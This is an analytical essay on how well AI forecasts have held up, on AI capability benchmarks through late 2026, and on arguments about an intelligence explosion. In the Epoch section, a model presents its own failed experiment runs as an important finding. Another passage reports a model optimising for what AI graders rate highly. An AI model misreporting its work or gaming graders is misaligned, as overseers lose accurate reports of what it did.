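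Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread early gains on benchmarks. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, AI can solve twice as many problems, so a comparable rise from 10% would be to 20%. Someone who looks only at the gain of two percentage points will expect 12%.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, revised her forecast even sooner. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. Her January forecast had not yet been proved wrong, and the 12-hour estimate was very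 uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish among the best systems.

A similar issue affects a coding benchmark in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a set of only 15 problems, as a commenter pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

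### The grading of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario gives numbers for specific dates, so they can compare its pace with the actual pace of change. A pace of 65% means that a change the scenario expected to take 65 days took 100.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, arrived at roughly 65% in February 2026. The result depends somewhat on how they combine the measures. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, or 84% if they took the median. The separate measures varied much more:

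- **Coding benchmark.** On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario's leading company had reached in June.
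- **Speed-up of AI research.** This was well behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

By August the estimate had risen to 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Progress may well have sped up, but the forecasters had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. That change alone could explain part of the rise.

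Their worst misses involved people's reactions to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened. The scenario's leading AI company also has better security than Anthropic or OpenAI now has. The largest error in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was on how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the forecasters chose to measure this showed no increase, although they believe that AI is much more prominent than a year earlier and that they may have picked a poor measure.

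Progress at 75% of the predicted pace is impressive for a scenario that many readers thought extreme. It still makes *AI 2027* somewhat too optimistic about timing, since an event it placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months. The average can also hide the most important measure, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario depends on that speed-up to reach superintelligence, and it is further behind schedule than revenue or computing power.

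### A survey that was about right

Forecasters did not always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group much more bullish than the experts in the tournament.

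| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

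These forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it. For three of the five benchmarks, somewhat more than 80% did.

### The dates that company leaders missed

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) objects that the second prediction is much the same as the first with a later date, and that such predictions tend to raise the share prices of Musk's companies. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

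AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts whose deadlines had passed by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold was correct. Musk's date was one of the four misses. In the others, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

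This seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. AI Forecast Ledger counts a forecast as wrong if it misses its date by any amount, while Todd looks at how late the event was. He estimates that things leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

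Six months late is a small error for a forecast about code, but the general forecasts have done worse. Musk's date slipped by two years in just over two years, so it came hardly any closer. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which leaves about a year for that to happen. Anthropic expected what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at only about 6%.

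### Benchmarks moved faster than the economy

The scored forecasts since 2022 mostly underestimated benchmark progress and revenue. But Todd and most of the forecasters he scored did not expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and it has not had them. Marcus, who disagrees with Todd about much else, also thinks that AI has barely affected the world economy.

Smaller effects on employment may have begun. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported a Stanford study that found employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Overall employment can remain stable despite such a fall, so the finding does not overturn Todd's conclusion, but it suggests that averages could hide early changes.

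An earlier analysis of AI forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found a similar split. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. Revenue is the main exception to the idea that AI becomes impressive quickly and useful slowly, because companies and individuals are paying far more for AI than even enthusiasts expected. However, customers may spend heavily on tools that have not yet made them much more productive.

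### Does this record carry over to superintelligence?

A forecast can be checked within a few years only if someone can measure the result by then, which favours forecasts about benchmarks. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, and AI companies work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives AI tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Forecasters could therefore have underestimated AI more on benchmarks than elsewhere.

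Some scorers also have a stake in the result. Todd had publicly argued for early dates, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and their organisation helped write Epoch AI's review. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to defend. But the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panels include people with very different views, also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The direction of the error is therefore well supported. Todd's favourable judgment of company leaders is less well supported, because it depends heavily on which of their statements he counted.

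Two of the studies suggest that accuracy on short-term forecasts is a poor guide to whose dates for superintelligence to adopt. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted AI research benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

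Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil's dates are later than Lifland's largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do, so rapid progress on them gives him little reason to change his mind. Such progress should matter more to the researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematics problem. If their late dates for general automation rest on the same low expectations, those dates are probably too late as well.

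The success of simple trend extrapolation supports the expectation that AI will keep getting better at measurable tasks for the next few years. It is no evidence for an intelligence explosion, which would require progress to become much faster than the trend.

A more direct test comes in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

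## Where does AI outperform people today, and where does it not?

By December 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and it could do research calculations in physics about as accurately as the experts who set them. The same models still produced graphics and research plans that an employer would send back. Much of the difference depends on how easily someone can check the answer.

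### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

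*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other famous problems that AI agents solved in the same year: the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

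djbinder found no evidence that AI mainly finds counterexamples, even though a computer can search through many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Lists of successes can mislead, because companies rarely announce the problems their AI failed to solve. Before it released its Astra model, OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the tokens (units of text) needed to find the solutions would have cost only about $2,000. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1–5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried, and noted that AI had by then solved only three of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's list. The failures included the Millennium Prize problems,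 two of which AI has since solved. djbinder's count is more informative than any company's announcement because it starts from a ranked list rather than from the successes.

It is harder to judge how much this has added to mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by METR, reports that the number of new papers in some areas has doubled in under a year. It calls the rate at which old lists of problems get solved a "crude metric" and concludes only that AI has probably sped up discovery.

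### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, drawn from current research, with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. One problem concerns a black hole-like object in four dimensions. To solve it, a physicist would find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

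Five AI agents tried all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without it:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of them wrong, but then consulted the physicists who had set the problems and found that the errors were in the physicists' own solutions. The one problem that no agent solved gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution relies on a slightly loose reading of the question.

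Each agent ran only once under each condition, so small differences in the table mean little. But Astra's score is too high to be luck, and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

However, Chandra and colleagues describe these problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in scientific work, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents that have to invent problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still worth solving, as a good researcher would. They haven't measured either weakness, but suggest both as possible reasons why AI has not yet made a notable breakthrough in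 physics by itself.

TheoPhysEval may also overstate the agents' ability, because it counts only the final number, and a correct number doesn't guarantee a sound derivation. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked answers to physics problems part by part. The five models they tested got between 49% and 68% of problems entirely right when they had to derive published results, and between 19% and 74% when the theoretical conditions had changed. Conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted even when the models had tools. These scores aren't directly comparable with TheoPhysEval's, because the problems differ and the models may too.

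### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

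The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday medicine than the journal's cases. A generalist who met one of the journal's cases would normally call in a specialist, so the 36% partly reflects a situation that hospitals try to avoid. Every case in both comparisons had a known diagnosis to mark answers against. The study is strong evidence that AI can reason from findings to a diagnosis, but weaker evidence about the rest of a doctor's work, such as examining patients and helping them decide on treatment.

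### ARC-AGI-3

In mathematics, physics and medicine, a model benefits from what it has read. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. The player enters small game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%.

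Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and memory, and the standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard harness, at 79%.

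Constantin's headline overstates the case, because no harness could have reached 99.9% with the models available in March. The score on the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the score on the adapted one shows what a model can do with good software built around it, which is how companies would use it.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "great and impressive" but denied that it proved AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be verified. Tests of ordinary work have since given his view considerable support.

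### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Their best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

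*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a graph with far too much information, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's house style.

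A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on a marking scheme. Hong and colleagues warn that these may have been the easier items, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes, which can take much of the time the AI saved.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems, because Epoch removes tasks once AI masters them, leaving only those it cannot yet do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on most first tries, and now partly automates that step.

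### Freelance projects, office work and robots

Other tests of long tasks give very different scores, largely because they define success differently.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if a client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, roughly double the next best model's rate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

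Scores are much higher on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where agents do tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, plus or minus about five points. Mercor sells its services to AI developers, so it has an interest in tests they find useful.

In another benchmark, ORGWorld, 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%, as EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports. A statement about what "AI" can do at work may therefore be true of only one or two models.

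Physical tasks are harder still for general-purpose models. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a system that mainly produces text, but few employers would accept a 39% failure rate from a worker, and the simulation leaves out some of the difficulties of a real building.

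### Why checkable tasks are easier for AI

Training has helped AI models most in coding and mathematics because programs can check the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In reinforcement learning, one method developers use to improve models, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The program can run software to see whether it works, and it can check a mathematical answer or verify a proof. Nobody can write such a program for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

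Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and a proof checker can identify it. Now suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing an excellent research plan. It can write 100 plans just as easily, but someone has to recognise the excellent ones. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that they can't yet do this reliably.

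A model can prove a famous theorem and still fail to notice which result in a report matters. The theorem has already been stated and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, whereas open-ended work includes deciding what counts as success.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable built a website with a piece on each of 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also gave confident interpretations of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

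Mollick wonders whether he failed to say what he wanted. He may have, but an experienced human designer would probably have asked. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, training with AI graders is an imperfect substitute for a real check, because the model may learn to get high ratings instead of doing the work well.

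The contrast between checkable and open-ended work is a matter of degree. Alpöge and Claude had to choose promising approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, which takes judgment, and the models Epoch AI tested failed on some fairly well-defined tasks. AI is also improving at open-ended work. In an earlier test, when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, AI failed at every task. The evidence so far fits a lag in open-ended work at least as well as it fits a permanent barrier.

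### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve to its success rate, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the model succeeds at most short tasks and fails at most long ones. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the crossing point depends on a handful of the longest tasks or lies beyond all of them. For example, if a model solves six out of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. This is why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain.

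Adding longer tasks is a lot of work because someone has to find out how long they take people. Timing a month-long task takes a month of a skilled person's time, and more if METR wants an average. Cotra notes that METR more often guesses the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it. The November update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and their lengths are estimates.

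The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 30-minute mark, so this finding casts little doubt on their recent progress. But no one knows whether the relationship between length and difficulty changes again for tasks that take weeks.

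Task length also doesn't measure judgment, so METR's update includes open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results.

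Tasks like these depend on human markers, who are slow and sometimes wrong. Chandra and colleagues would have given Astra too low a score if they had trusted the physicists' original solutions. As models approach and exceed the ability of the people marking them, disagreements become harder to interpret. The physics experts could settle theirs by rechecking the calculation, but it is much less clear what would settle a disagreement about whether a research plan is interesting.

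### What do the results imply for "across domains"?

AI has not yet surpassed people, because current models are worse than ordinary professionals at designing a graphic, planning an experiment and choosing what to emphasise. But these systems are not narrow either, since one general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, can do research calculations in eleven areas of physics and learn unfamiliar games.

Skill at one task predicts skill at others less reliably in AI than in people. Enthusiasts overlook this when they treat the mathematical results as a sign that AI is about to surpass people at everything else, and Herbert Simon's generation made a similar mistake about chess. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely learn to tell when an experiment had failed because of its set-up, but we can't safely assume the same of AI. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's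 index of benchmark performance, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also came first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, despite being weak at software engineering.

Some sceptics respond to each AI success by pointing to what AI still cannot do. A few important exceptions are enough to refute the claim that AI has already surpassed people across domains, but they are a poor reason to think it will not. Some failures will remain until AI overcomes the last one, so their existence doesn't show how long that will take. The speed at which AI overcomes them matters more, and the share of projects it can do on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold.

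A sceptic can avoid the problem by naming a task and a standard in advance. Marcus partly did so in September, when he predicted that AI would have trouble with open-ended tasks before Epoch AI published its results. Enthusiasts could do the same by saying which open-ended tasks they expect AI to master next, and by when.

These tests leave some domains unexamined. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of GDPx because they wanted the fields where the best models would be most valuable. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and excludes dealing with other people, which he acknowledges is part of most jobs. None of the tests described here measures moral advice or the forecasting of world events. They mostly cover work that one person could do alone at a desk, so AI could surpass people at all of it without having shown that it can run a school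 or settle a dispute.

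## Could AI that improves AI lead to superintelligence?

AI should be comparatively good at AI research, because the work is mostly done at a desk and a computer can score many of the results. According to an old argument, this skill alone would produce superintelligence, because AI that designs better AI would set off an intelligence explosion. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it is much less clear that the speed-up will keep growing by itself.

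### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers worked it out in detail in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). With an added point about copying that matters in later versions, it goes as follows:

1. Human intelligence is not a physical maximum. The brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a machine has neither limit.
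2. People will eventually build a machine as intelligent as themselves. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it on purpose.
3. The machine's owners can copy it and run it on faster chips. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, but only minutes to copy a program.
4. The methods that produced the machine can also produce a somewhat better one.
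5. A better machine is better at designing machines, so it can design one that is better still. This repeats until machines are far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers allowed centuries for people to build the machine. His conclusion also holds only if nothing prevents intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. A war or a decision not to go ahead could prevent it.

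A method that produces human-level intelligence won't necessarily produce anything more intelligent. Parents can produce a human-level intelligence by having a child, but they can't extend that method to produce a cleverer one. Chalmers thought machines would be different if people built them by a method that can be extended, as machine learning can with more computing power or better training.

The claim that the process repeats is the most doubtful. Chalmers's argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, then after 50 improvements the newest machine is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than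 about 21% better than the original. A machine could therefore improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

### A model of the loop

Economists who study research have an equation that makes this more precise. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

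Here c is a constant, and λ measures the returns to more research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A gives:

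growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Writers on the subject usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. In the long run, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 1 and r = 2, then β = 0.5 and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If r = 0.5, then β = 2 and each doubling takes twice as long. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a year:

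| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 25 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take six years if r is 1.2 and 25 years if r is 0.8. That difference in r is small, given how hard r is to measure.

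The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on how much work AI researchers duplicate. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last if they duplicate none, but 84% as long if they duplicate enough to lower λ to 0.5.

With r = 2 and λ = 1, the equation also predicts infinitely many doublings within about three years and five months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but software could probably improve a lot before then. A person becomes competent after hearing and reading perhaps a few hundred million words, whereas language models train on trillions. The comparison is imperfect because people also inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but it suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

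If r were below 1, better software alone could not keep progress accelerating. Progress would not stop, though, since companies could still buy more chips and hire more people.

### What do estimates of r rest on?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If effort doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2.

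In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) infer from such estimates that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled the performance or efficiency of software, which would put r above 1. The estimates they cite cover four areas: computer vision, the amount of practice reinforcement learning systems need, programs that solve logic problems, and linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. All four are much narrower than improving a general-purpose AI. The data on computer vision cover only ten years, and those on reinforcement learning only four.

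Research effort is also difficult to measure. A researcher could count authors, papers or spending, and these can grow at very different rates. Suppose someone estimates that r is 1.4, but effort grew twice as fast as they thought. The true value is then 0.7, which means the loop slows down instead of accelerating.

The estimates may also overstate how much progress came from researchers' effort. Computing power grew enormously while these fields advanced, so researchers could run many more experiments each year, and some of the progress may have come from those additional experiments. If so, AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips would get less out of each doubling of effort than human researchers did in the past.

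These estimates make an r above 1 plausible, but they cannot rule out an r below 1.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume growth they have not shown to be likely. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom provided it.

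One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, since they too will make the easiest improvements first.

This is a good reason to expect β to be greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. r can be large even when ideas get harder to find, as it was for chips. Over roughly four decades, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. This did not lead to an explosion because chips did not do the research and the number of researchers did not grow with chip density. We can infer little about r for AI software from the figure for chips,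 but it shows that "ideas get harder to find" is not enough to refute the hypothesis.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. If intelligence in general grows the same way, software could become a thousand times more efficient without AI becoming a thousand times more intelligent.

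The result behind this objection depends on the unit. A player who gains 400 Elo points has odds of ten to one against their former self, and one who gains 800 has odds of a hundred to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has a natural unit for general intelligence, so it is unclear whether its growth is fast or slow. This is just as much a problem for the people Thorstad criticises, because "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without such a unit. The surpassing claim doesn't depend on one, and AI that improved slowly could still make it true.

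Thorstad is right that Chalmers's argument doesn't establish the growth it depends on. That is a reason to doubt the argument, but it isn't evidence that growth will be slow. Measurements from AI companies have since begun to provide some of the missing evidence.

### Would experiments hold AI researchers back?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. An AI company could have a million excellent automated researchers and still not have enough chips for their experiments.

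How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. A common assumption is that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With the same number of chips, a hundred times as much labour would then produce ten times as much research. This halves λ in the equation above, and therefore r. An r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and software progress would slow down.

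However, better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. If this were true of every experiment, the effective supply of experiments would grow with A, and r would return to its original value. But some ideas seem to work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them near the largest scale, which keeps growing. The actual r is probably somewhere between these two cases.

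AI can also help researchers get more from each experiment by improving its design and catching mistakes before it starts. The gains are limited, especially if some of the work can't be automated at all. If AI makes tasks that take up 20% of a researcher's time a thousand times faster, the researcher gets only 25% more done. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of ten.

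### The argument from growth in research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse make another argument, which doesn't depend on AI software improving itself. They say that global research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster. Total research effort will therefore start to grow much faster once AI contributes about as much as human researchers.

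They base this on several trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold each year, and improvements made after the main training run add roughly another threefold gain. They estimate from trends like these and the growing supply of chips that the research effort AI can provide grows about 25-fold a year.

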